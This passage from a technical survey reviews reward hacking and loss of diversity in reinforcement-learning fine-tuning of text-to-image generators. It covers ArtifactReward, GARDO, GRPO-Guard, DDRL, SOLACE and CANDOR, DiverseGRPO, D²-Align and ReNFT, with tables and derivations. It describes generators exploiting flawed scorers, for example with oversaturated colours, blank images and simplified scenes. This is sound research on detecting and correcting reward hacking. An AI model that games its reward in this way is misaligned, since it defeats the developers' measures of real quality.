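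Research on reward gradients continues for scorers that are differentiable. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) reduces the design of these methods to four choices: which image the scorer receives, which steps carry the gradient, how much each step counts, and what to do with the gradient that runs through earlier steps. On three flow models, the paper's three variants beat the strongest earlier reward-gradient methods on most metrics.

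Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, also train in the style of DRaFT-K. When they optimised only the CLIP score, it rose by 7.3% in 400 steps while two human-preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. They attribute reward hacking partly to loss functions of the form C − R, which use the same target C for all prompts although images for some prompts can't reach it. But in this form C has no effect on training, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Their remedy may still help, because it compares each image with the best combinations of scores that the generator has achieved for the same prompt, which gives training a reachable target. It also requires several candidates per prompt, which reward gradients had made unnecessary.

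## ArtifactReward: how trained generators exploit reward models

Hong and colleagues studied reward hacking directly, whereas the written numbers in the DDPO experiments and the dark pictures in the Pref-GRPO experiments turned up in studies with other aims. Hong's team trained one generator with four different rewards and measured each run with metrics that were not part of its reward. All four runs produced badly distorted objects, so the team built another reward, ArtifactReward, to penalise the distortions.

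### What each reward produced

The generator was Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive model that both interprets and generates images. The four rewards were HPS, the human-preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics collapsed soon afterwards.

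Training on a single reward mainly raised that reward's score and those of similar scorers. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score but lowered measures of prompt matching. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered the scores for preference, aesthetics and image quality. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, although training on HPS had raised it in the DanceGRPO experiments.

Training changed the images in ways that fit each reward. HPS led to vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the centre, which made it easy to detect but reduced variety and realism. The mixture of rewards still produced oversaturated images.

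The distortions appeared under every reward. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues describe this as a blind spot that generators exploit, but their figures suggest that the rewards mostly failed to correct faults the 1B model already had before training. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a multimodal model judges how faithful a picture is to reality, the original model scored 0.764 and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784.

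### How often scorers prefer the intact picture

To test the scorers, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators had found artifacts in only one of them. A scorer gets one point for ranking the artifact-free image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Intact image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy | Average advantage of intact image |
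|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

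The last column uses the counts to calculate the average advantage the intact image would get if each pair were a GRPO group of two. The higher-scoring image would get +1 and the other −1, and a tie would give both zero. Under HPS, the intact image's average would be only 0.07. Updates would still be full-sized, but they would push the generator towards damaged images almost as often as away from them. HPS would also keep rewarding bright colour, and nothing would correct any distortion that came with it.

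With 202 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about 0.035, so HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from chance on this test. MANIQA and the aesthetic score fall clearly below 0.5, so training on either would tend to reinforce artifacts in pictures like these.

Grounding DINO, ORM and UnifiedReward fail differently, by often giving both images the same score. When their scores differ, they favour the intact image in 74% to 78% of cases, slightly below ArtifactReward's 80%. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", Grounding DINO gave both images 0.9, while HPS scored the damaged image higher (0.290) than the intact one (0.227).

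An accuracy near 0.5 does not prove that a scorer ignores artifacts, because the two pictures in a pair also differ in composition and colour, and these differences may outweigh the artifacts. Comparing each picture with a damaged copy of itself would isolate the effect of artifacts, as in the super-resolution experiments on local defects. The mixed comparison is more realistic for training, though, because candidates in a group also differ in many ways at once.

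### Turning a question into a reward

ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a general multimodal language model, without changing its weights. The model receives a picture with a question about whether it contains artifacts, and the reward comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

A picture with p_no = 0.6 and p_yes = 0.2 therefore scores 0.75. Hong and colleagues tune only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. They start by asking whether the image contains any artifacts that look unrealistic, then improve the question as follows.

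1. Find the labelled images that the current question leads the model to misjudge.
2. Show a language model samples of these errors and ask it to explain what is wrong with the question.
3. Have it write revised questions.
4. Score every question by the log-likelihood it gives to the correct labels, keep the best few, and repeat.

One resulting question includes instructions for the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

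Hong and colleagues report no split between the images used for tuning and the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may partly reflect tuning on the same images. A single question can hold little information about particular images, which limits the problem. If the search had picked the best of 20 equally good questions on the test pairs themselves, luck would have raised the measured accuracy by only about 0.06. ArtifactReward would probably still beat ImageReward, but new pairs labelled by other people would be a better test. Hong and colleagues also do not report the accuracy of the initial question, so it is unclear how much the search improved it.

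### Effects on the generator

The main benchmark is WISE, on which GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The arrows in the table show the effect of adding ArtifactReward to each reward. Figures for the larger Janus-Pro-7B come from the same study.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
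| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every row. On the 1B model, aesthetics fell only in the runs that included HPS, which supports Hong and colleagues' explanation that the drop comes from less exaggerated colour. Prompt consistency changed less, rising from 0.296 to 0.300 for HPS and from 0.291 to 0.315 for Grounding DINO.

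The table also complicates the account of reward hacking, because every reward made the 1B model more realistic than the original, even without ArtifactReward. Only the 7B model lost realism, dropping from 0.55 to 0.47 under HPS and to 0.52 under Grounding DINO, possibly because it was more realistic to begin with.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the 1B model's EvalAlign score from 0.757 to 0.930, a much larger change than any of the original rewards had produced. EvalAlign, WISE and the study's third benchmark all use multimodal models as judges. These models could share some of ArtifactReward's errors, so a comparison by human judges would be stronger evidence.

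ArtifactReward can probably be exploited too. It ranks the damaged picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and training will favour any damage that the model fails to detect. A generator could also exploit the instruction to ignore artistic styles by drawing everything as a painting, so that distorted anatomy looks deliberate. Very plain pictures might also score well because they contain little that could go wrong. Training on ArtifactReward alone would have shown how it fails, but Hong and colleagues did not do this. In their runs, the other reward limited such shortcuts. A developer could also label new failures and repeat the search.

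### Mixing rewards

Combining several rewards is a common defence. It works when the scorers make different mistakes, because a trick that raises one score then lowers another. On WISE, the 7B model trained on both HPS and Grounding DINO beat the models trained on either reward alone in consistency, realism and aesthetics. Its consistency was 0.478, compared with 0.416 for HPS alone and 0.445 for Grounding DINO alone.

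A mixture does not help with an error that all its scorers share. With the 1B model, the mixture scored 0.784 on EvalAlign, and Grounding DINO alone scored 0.783. ArtifactReward adds information that the other two scorers lack, which explains why adding it made a much larger difference.

A developer who tracks only an average reward can also miss a drop in one of its component scores. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained a video generator on the average of three scores, for visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. Training with DanceGRPO produced the highest average, but the text score fell by 16% for videos made from text and by 28% for videos made from a starting image.

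Extra rewards can also slow progress on the main one. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to render text, with 80% of the reward weight on text accuracy and 10% each on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Text accuracy improved much more slowly than with their own method, which uses the same two scorers only to decide where to apply a penalty.

### Changing the penalty

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, the KL penalty protected image quality but slowed training. GARDO applies the penalty only to candidates whose reward looks unreliable, typically about 10% of a batch. For each candidate x, it compares the training reward R with K other reward models:

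$$U(x) = w_R(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w_n(x).$$

Here w is the share of the batch that a candidate image outscores under a given scorer. If a candidate image outscores 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. It is likely to be penalized because it scores highly only on the training reward.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator after a set number of steps, or earlier if the KL divergence exceeds a limit. As in StyleVAR, replacing the reference at the KL limit relaxes the constraint just when the generator has moved furthest from the reference.

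A third part of the method encourages variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the candidate's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured in DINOv3's feature space. The printed formula shrinks these advantages, although He and colleagues call the step amplification. The average distance between pictures in a group is about 0.2, so positive advantages fall to roughly a fifth of their size or less, while negative ones stay the same.

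In the text-rendering experiments, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started with a text score of 0.58 and a score of 9.70 on HPSv3, a later version of HPS. After 600 steps, the results were:

| Method | Text score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 |
| The same, with a KL penalty of 0.01 on every candidate | 0.86 | 9.89 |
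| GARDO without the variety term | 0.91 | 9.22 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 |

GARDO learned nearly as fast as training without a penalty and kept the original model's HPSv3 score. The variety term accounts for a substantial part of the preserved score, since HPSv3 is 9.22 without it. On GenEval, GARDO matched the 0.95 reached without a penalty, but HPSv3 fell to 9.27, so some damage remained.

These results don't separate the effect of selecting uncertain candidates from the effect of a weaker average penalty. GARDO's penalty has a weight of 0.04 but applies to about a tenth of the candidates, so its average weight is about 0.004, less than half that of the uniform penalty in the table. The main comparison doesn't include a uniform penalty of 0.004. The choice of scorers is also questionable because one of the two, the aesthetic score, rated the damaged picture higher in 58% of Hong and colleagues'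 pairs.

The second row of the table relates to the illusory advantage described in the Pref-GRPO paper. Removing the division by the standard deviation recovered 13% of the loss in HPSv3, 40% of the loss in PickScore and 53% of the loss in the aesthetic score. The division therefore explains part of the damage in this run, but much of it remains when the division is removed.

### Changing the update rule

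Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace the problem to clipping, which should stop a single batch from reinforcing a high-scoring candidate too strongly. Let Δμ be the old generator's mean for a denoising step minus the new one's. The logarithm of the probability ratio is

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\delta} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

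The second term is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the first is never positive, so ratios tend to fall below 1. In the Flow-GRPO runs that Wang and colleagues measured, no ratio exceeded the upper limit, so clipping never restrained the reinforcement of good candidates. Ratios fell below the lower limit in large numbers only at the last step.

GRPO-Guard adds back the first term and multiplies the rest by σ_t√δ. This leaves −Δμ·ε, which is centred on zero and varies less from step to step. The method also divides each step's loss by the step length δ. In Flow-GRPO, the largest per-step gradient was about 20 times the smallest, and this change reduces the ratio to about 2.5.

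Wang and colleagues measured image quality with the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 1. After training on text rendering, Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty scored 0.88 for quality and GRPO-Guard scored 0.99, with text scores of 0.94 and 0.93. After training on GenEval, their quality scores were 0.84 and 0.89, so GRPO-Guard's quality loss was only about a third smaller. GRPO-Guard used a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate on this model, which may explain some of the difference.

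The same experiments revealed a drawback of TempFlow-GRPO's step weights. They sped up learning considerably, but image quality began to fall much earlier.

*GRPO-Guard* also tests its method with a KL penalty on text rendering, and reports that it produces better-quality images than Flow-GRPO with the same penalty.

### Changing the data

Ye and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty fails because it compares the generator's predictions with the reference model's on the generator's own partly denoised images. As training changes these images, they become unlike any in the reference model's training data. The penalty measures only the difference between the predictions, so it can be small when both are wrong. In one run with a heavy penalty, the divergence levelled off but noisy textures still appeared in the videos.

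Their method, DDRL, replaces the penalty with ordinary diffusion training on a fixed set of images. A simplified loss for one step is

$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \frac{A}{\beta}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t).$$

The first term is the error in predicting the noise added to an image from the dataset. The second is the usual policy-gradient term for a candidate with advantage A. The dataset can be real images or images the original model generated before training. Either way, the generator must still be able to denoise a full range of normal images while it is trained to increase the reward. DDRL also saves memory because it keeps no reference model during training.

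For text rendering, Ye and colleagues used images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DDRL raised the text score from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly less than Flow-GRPO's 0.845. But in side-by-side comparisons, DDRL's share of human votes was 22.1 percentage points higher than Flow-GRPO's and 53.0 points higher than DanceGRPO's. The baselines produced simpler pictures built around large, central lettering. In the video experiments, voters also preferred DDRL to the original model in all eight settings, by 4.2 to 22.9 points. The fifteen voters were all researchers, but they did not know which method had produced each video.

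Ye and colleagues also suggest using the ordinary diffusion loss as a warning sign, which requires no human votes. When a trained model's loss had risen by more than 10%, its outputs mostly showed reward hacking.

GARDO, GRPO-Guard and DDRL were all tested on text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore as an outside metric:

| Defence | Text score, baseline → defence | PickScore, original model | PickScore, baseline | PickScore, defence |
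|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARDO | 0.93 → 0.92 | 22.40 | 21.82 | 22.41 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.94 → 0.93 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| DDRL | 0.845 → 0.823 | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.865 |

The prompts and the scaling of PickScore differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Each defence lowered text accuracy by one or two points and restored most or all of the lost PickScore. The papers attribute the problem to different parts of the training method, but their remedies have similar effects on this task, so probably none of these faults is the whole cause. All three defences leave the reward unchanged, so the pictures that exploit it still score highest and the generator is only less likely to produce them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for GRPO-Guard.

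### Scoring with the generator's own denoising

Another option is to do without an external reward model. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, introduce SOLACE, which adds noise to a finished candidate image and has the generator predict that noise. The reward is the negative logarithm of the prediction error. The idea is that a generator trained on many captioned pictures will predict the noise more accurately for images that look real and fit the prompt.

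This reward is easy to exploit because noise is simplest to identify on a blank background. When Kim and Cho trained on all denoising steps, the generator collapsed to blank or textureless images. Training on only the last 60% of the steps prevented this. Kim and Cho report gains in composition and text rendering. In tests by Lee and colleagues, however, the published SOLACE model had the same text score as the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (0.626) and nearly the same GenEval score (0.692 against 0.687).

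Lee and colleagues found that SOLACE's score mostly measures how simple a picture is. Among candidates for the same prompt, the score had a correlation of about −0.75 with image complexity, measured by compressed file size. The score ranked the more correct of two candidates higher in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on text rendering, which is no better than chance.

Their own reward, CANDOR, measures how much the prompt helps. It computes the denoising error twice, once with an empty prompt and once with the real prompt c:

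$$D = \log \mathrm{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \mathrm{MSE}(c).$$

Suppose a nearly blank picture has an error of 0.10 with or without the prompt, while a detailed, accurate picture has an error of 0.40 without it and 0.36 with it. SOLACE scores the blank picture higher because its error is smaller. CANDOR gives the blank picture 0 and the detailed one log(0.40/0.36), or about 0.11. Anything that increases both errors by the same factor cancels out in the ratio.

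CANDOR ranked the more correct candidate higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text rendering, and had almost no correlation with complexity. Used as the only reward, it raised the text score from 0.626 to 0.704 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. When Lee and colleagues ran the same training with plain self-confidence as the reward, the text score fell to 0.446 and GenEval to 0.474, and the pictures became visibly simpler.

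CANDOR is a weak signal compared with the direct reward for text accuracy, which raised Flow-GRPO's text score to 0.92. CANDOR's text score peaked at 0.722 after 1,520 iterations and fell to 0.704 by iteration 2,000, although one run isn't enough to tell whether that is a trend. CANDOR may also miss the distortions that ArtifactReward targets, since a prompt that mentions a tennis racket could help the generator denoise a misshapen racket as much as a normal one.

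### Checking separate facts

A single score for a whole picture can hide which requirement the picture fails. In *Visual Jev Rewards* (October 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues break the score into yes-or-no questions. Their task is to place particular people or objects from reference photographs into a new scene. If the prompt asks for the man in one photograph to hold the dog in another, a picture of him holding a different dog, with the right dog standing nearby, contains both subjects and the right action but is still wrong. The question is therefore whether this man is holding this dog, and the answer is yes only if both identities and the action are correct.

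GPT-5.4 writes the questions from the prompt and photographs before training starts, so every candidate is scored on the same questions. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 2,477 labelled examples, estimates the probability that the answer to each question is yes. The reward is the average of these probabilities.

After 30 GRPO updates on 200 tasks, the generator's overall score rose from 41.78 to 52.50 out of 100. Training on direct scores from a much larger 27-billion-parameter model gave 51.84. Each method was run only once, so the 0.66-point gap could easily be due to chance. A separate comparison with human rankings found no significant advantage to scoring with the questions. GPT-5.4 also assigned the final scores, so its biases affected both the reward and the evaluation. The clearer benefits are that a small model did about as well as a large one and that a developer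 can see which requirement failed.

Averaging the answers makes the reward exploitable. The training tasks have about eight questions each, so failing one completely lowers the reward by only about 0.12. A generator could draw the wrong dog and make up the loss with slightly higher probabilities on the other questions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Using the lowest probability as the reward would prevent this, but then one mistaken answer from the verifier could give an otherwise correct picture a low score.

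## Loss of diversity: DiverseGRPO, D²-Align and ReNFT

Most rewards in the earlier sections score one picture at a time, so a generator that produces the same excellent picture for every seed can still get the highest score. GRPO needs varied candidates to learn, but each update shifts probability towards the kind of picture that scored best, so later groups are less varied.

### Why reward training narrows the output

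Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, analyse this by sorting the possible pictures for a prompt into modes, such as front views and side views. Mode k has probability w_k and average reward r̄_k. When training only maximises the expected reward, the probabilities follow

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big).$$

A mode grows if its reward is above the current average and shrinks if it is below. For two modes, the equation gives

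$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \bar r_1 - \bar r_2.$$

The log-odds change at a constant rate, so even a tiny lasting difference in reward eventually gives one mode all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it.

How far the penalty can hold collapse back follows from the best policy under it. With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

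$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Define a new distribution that multiplies the reference probability of each picture y by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β log Z + β log(π*/π_ref). Substituting this for R in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

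$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Physicists call the exponential form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

Suppose the original generator draws a dog in profile half the time and head-on half the time. People like both equally, but the scorer gives head-on pictures 0.1 more. At the optimum, the odds in favour of head-on pictures are exp(0.1/β):

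| β | Odds | Head-on : profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73 : 27 |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3 : 0.7 |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | effectively 100 : 0 |

These figures use raw rewards. If training divides rewards by the group's standard deviation σ, the effective penalty weight is βσ. In an evenly split group, σ is 0.05, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.005 and the odds become e²⁰. As head-on pictures become more common, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens further.

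### When the objective itself favours collapse

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that lost diversity is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. More computation or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to it. Their argument rests on how probable one output y is relative to another, y′, at the optimum. Z cancels from this ratio:

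$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = e^{(R(y)-R(y'))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

The optimum is narrow when β is small and the rewards are unequal, as in the dog example, or when the rewards are equal but the reference probabilities are very unequal. For instance, if the original model draws nine head-on dogs for every profile and both score the same, the optimum keeps the 9 to 1 ratio for any β.

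When two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more probable at the optimum. In one of the paper's simulations, a mode with reward 0.75 starts out about 6.7 times as probable as a mode with reward 1.0. The two are equally probable at the optimum when β is about 0.132, and the higher-reward mode is more probable only when β is smaller.

The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good outputs become equally probable. It picks a threshold τ and an anchor z, which is the good output with the highest reference probability. Any output y with a reward of at least τ then receives

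$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Inserting this reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good output ends up with the same probability as the anchor. In the 9-to-1 example with β = 0.1, the profile picture gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward, so they get no bonus for being rare.

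The paper's title overstates its result. The optimum keeps both modes when β is large compared with the reward gap, and when rewards are equal, training preserves an existing imbalance without adding to it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and on models that generate molecules, where the probability of an output is easy to compute. For a flow model, calculating the probability of a finished image takes a lot of computation. Also, if all good images were equally probable, kinds of image with more possible variations would still get a larger share.

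*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. Training balances when this ratio is the same for every outcome, so probability becomes proportional to reward. For example, two modes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 settle at probabilities of about 53% and 47%. This method also requires knowing the probability of each outcome.

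### What falling variety does to later updates

Training can reinforce a mode only if the mode appears in the sampled group. With 24 candidates per group, a mode with a probability of 27% appears in 99.9% of groups. At the 0.7% share in the table above, it appears in only 15%. Training then has few chances to reinforce profile pictures, even if a developer corrects the reward.

The advantages also become less informative. Once all the candidates are dogs seen head-on in similar lighting, their rewards are nearly tied, the situation Pref-GRPO was meant to address. Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReNFT* that optimising the remaining differences only sharpens the scorer's preference.

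### Measuring variety

The most direct measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of images generated for the same prompt. Bao and colleagues generate 12 images for each of 100 prompts, which gives 66 pairs per prompt, and measure distance with DreamSim, LPIPS and DINOv3.

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different images. It starts from a matrix K of similarities between n images, with ones on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

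$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The two measures behave differently. Suppose images are either identical (distance 0, similarity 1) or completely different (distance 1, similarity 0):

| Twelve images | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| Eleven the same, one different | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| Two kinds, six of each | 0.55 | 2 |
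| Four kinds, three of each | 0.82 | 4 |
| All different | 1 | 12 |

The average distance is almost the same for four kinds of image as for twelve, while the Vendi score triples. But the Vendi score can't exceed the number of images, so a small sample won't show how many kinds the generator can produce. Both measures also depend on the similarity model. A model that mainly compares subjects may not detect that every picture has the same warm tint.

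Neither measure accounts for quality. Twelve pictures count as varied if each is deformed in a different way, or if half of them don't match the prompt. The original generator's diversity is therefore not an ideal target, because some of it comes from mistakes that training should remove. Measuring distances only between pictures that match the prompt would help.

DivGenBench measures how widely a generator's pictures vary across prompts. The benchmark, introduced in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for facial identity, artistic style, layout and tone. Each prompt specifies an attribute, such as a black-and-white photograph, and each category has its own metric for variation. The benchmark can detect a generator that gives everyone the same face or ignores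 requests for dark pictures. But it doesn't test variation between seeds, so a generator that follows every keyword but draws the same picture for every seed could still get a high score.

### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for rare kinds of picture

DiverseGRPO makes a candidate's reward depend on the rest of its group. It computes the DreamSim distance d_ij between every pair of candidates and converts it into a similarity, exp(−d_ij²/2s²), where s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering then uses these similarities to divide the group into clusters. A candidate in a cluster of n_k pictures, out of N in the group, receives

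$$R_i = Q_i + 0.7\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}},$$

where Q_i is the ordinary quality score. In a group of 12 with clusters of nine and three, the bonuses are 0.81 and 1.40. If both clusters have six pictures, the bonuses are equal and cancel out of the advantages.

In the dog example, assuming no KL penalty and exactly one mode per cluster, the bonus offsets the 0.1 gap in reward when the split is about 55 to 45. If head-on pictures become more common than that, the larger bonus for profiles pushes the head-on share back down. The KL penalty has to be strong to keep both modes, whereas this bonus grows as a mode becomes rare.

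The balance between Q and the bonus depends on the units of Q. In the paper's results, PickScore is about 0.88 and improves by only a few thousandths. A bonus gap of 0.59 added to such a score would outweigh almost any difference in quality, so the two terms presumably need a common scale.

The second part of the method changes the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variation between pictures. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is weakest in these steps, because it divides by the variance of the added noise. DiverseGRPO removes that division and penalises the squared change in the generator's mean step:

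$$L_{\text{reg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

for the first four steps, with no penalty afterwards. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and equal step lengths, this treats the same change in velocity alike at each of the four steps. The generator remains free to adjust fine detail later.

With PickScore as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average DreamSim distance was 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, and PickScore was slightly higher (0.884 compared with 0.881). On FLUX.1-dev, the distance was 0.158 compared with 0.138. The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so part of the improvement may come from having one at all. In the paper's comparison of components, the new penalty alone increased diversity, and adding the bonus increased it considerably further.

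In Bao and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the distance was 0.242 before training, 0.122 after Flow-GRPO and 0.163 after DiverseGRPO. DiverseGRPO therefore avoided only about a third of the drop that Flow-GRPO caused.

### D²-Align: correcting the scorer's taste

Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model. HPS-v2.1 tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, but the generator's oily, over-rendered picture still scored well. Adding "realistic" to the prompt given to the scorer lowered the score. Their method, D²-Align, learns a similar correction as a direction in the scorer's text embedding, so nobody has to choose the words.

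HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the cosine between its embedding and the prompt's embedding e. D²-Align keeps the generator fixed and learns a vector b, which it uses to build a corrected prompt embedding:

$$e_\pm = \operatorname{normalize}(e \pm b), \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \omega = 1.5.$$

For a small b, this is roughly e + 2b. The first stage learns the b that maximises the corrected score of pictures from the original generator, and the effect becomes reliable after about 2,000 steps. The second stage freezes b and uses the reward's gradient to train the generator on the corrected score.

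It isn't obvious why maximising the score should reveal a bias. One likely explanation is that b moves the prompt embedding towards features that the original generator's pictures share. The corrected reward would then give higher scores to pictures that still resemble the original ones, with much the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If so, D²-Align works partly by keeping the generator close to the original, and not only by correcting the reward's bias.

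The results on FLUX.1-dev, with HPS-v2.1 as the reward for all three trained models, were:

| | Original | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Style (higher) | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Layout (higher) | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Tone (higher) | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
| HPS-v2.1 (higher) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
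| GenEval (higher) | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of the original model's style score, while D²-Align improved on the original model in all four categories. D²-Align traded some HPS for this improvement, which is reasonable if part of that score came from a glossy look. Its GenEval score still fell slightly.

The corrected reward can stop a shared glossy style from taking over, but it still scores each picture separately, so it doesn't reward the generator for producing different pictures from different seeds. DivGenBench can't show whether D²-Align's pictures vary across seeds, and Chen and colleagues report no seed-to-seed distances in their main results.

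### ReNFT: repairing a collapsed generator

ReNFT restores diversity to a generator that has already lost it through reward training. Bao and colleagues argue that this training mostly redistributes probability among pictures the original generator could already draw, so the lost modes are suppressed rather than deleted. They apply 50 further training steps to a generator with high reward and low diversity, which had been trained with DiffusionNFT, the method that learns from finished pictures without noisy sampling steps.

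The repair uses denoising steps from three sources: the original generator (b), the trained generator with the prompt (θ), and the trained generator with an empty prompt (u). Pictures made with the empty prompt show what training has led the generator to add without being asked. After training on PickScore, they were mostly warm-toned, detailed portraits of women, and after training on GenEval, they were isolated figures on plain backgrounds.

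1. Generate 24 pictures with an empty prompt. From 1,000 candidate prompts, select those that least resemble these pictures, since the generator's habits are easiest to expose there.
2. For each selected prompt, generate two pictures from the same starting noise. One repeats the pattern bθθ over 36 denoising steps, and the other repeats θθu.
3. Score both pictures with the original reward. Move the generator towards the better one and away from the worse one.
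4. With PickScore, if the bθθ picture wins fewer than half of the pairs, reverse the closest results until it accounts for half.

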